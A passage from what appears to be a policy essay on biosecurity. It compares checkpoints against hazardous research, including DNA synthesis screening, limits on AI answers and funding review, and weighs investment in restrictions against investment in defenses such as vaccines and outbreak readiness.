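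Such a law has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of American companies that make DNA. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, wrote to the White House science office that month and quoted the open letter's warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode." The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry would run. But leaders of the DNA companies, which would bear most of the cost, signed too, partly because careful manufacturers now compete with careless ones.

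Screening abroad depends on other governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards in order to sell to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. One supplier in ten would still fail, so they also want to keep outsiders from finding out which ones.

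### What each checkpoint sees

| Checkpoint | What it sees | Who runs it | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A plan | Registries and journals | Exploratory work, surprising results, scientists who don't register |
| Funding review | A project | Governments, charities and investors | Surprising results, private money without review, laboratories in other countries |
| Publication review | A paper | Journals and preprint servers | Papers already public, material posted elsewhere |
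| Limits on AI answers | A question, or one user's series of questions | AI companies | Openly released models, trained users with a plausible purpose |
| DNA screening | An order | DNA manufacturers and makers of benchtop machines | Uncertified suppliers, unlisted sequences, methods that need no synthetic DNA |

People at the first three checkpoints have to predict what a reader might combine with the work they review. An AI company may see the combination, and a DNA manufacturer may see what somebody wants to make from it. Both can also respond when a better search tool makes an old set of papers hazardous, because they don't have to withdraw anything from the literature.

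Mistakes also usually do less harm at the later checkpoints. If a manufacturer holds a harmless order, the scientist can explain its purpose and wait, but if a funder refuses a harmless project, nobody may ever learn what it would have found. This matters because most alarms about rare dangers will be false. For hazards that come from combining findings, the later checkpoints are probably the better place for most new effort. Early review remains the best way to stop an experiment whose plan alone shows that it is too dangerous, because once the result exists, every later safeguard has to keep working.

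### Should the money go to defenses instead?

Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. They also help regardless of which papers an attacker combined, so nobody has to guess the combination in advance. You similarly wants at least as much attention to what AI can do for biosecurity as to the threats it poses. In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the lab's funders, according to Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026).

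People who build defenses need open science. Smith and Sandbrink want tighter control of a small class of research, but they think that for most biology, more openness helps the world deal with epidemics by making research faster and more reliable. They also warn that scientists with sloppy or invented data could use security as an excuse for hiding it. Every restriction, even one that works, therefore hinders defense to some extent.

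The main objection to relying on defenses is that they take time to build. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software improves more quickly than anyone can build physical infrastructure. They treat delaying an attack as the first layer of defense, followed by detecting it, withstanding it and fighting the disease. RAND's August 2026 report recommends nine measures, from controlling sensitive data and materials to preparing for outbreaks, which Guerra described to Owens as a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches." *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) urges governments to build these layers before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, also combine prevention, detection and response in one framework,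 because they think a well-prepared country is a less attractive target.

Layers of checks add less protection when the same people can get past all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funding review, an AI filter and a DNA screen each stop 60% of attempts. If their failures are independent, only about 6% of attempts get past all three. If the same 40% get past every one, the second and third checks add nothing. A novice who depends on a commercial chatbot and a mail-order supplier could be stopped at several points. A government laboratory with its own money, models and machines may avoid all three checks, so a country has to rely much more on its defenses against such a laboratory.
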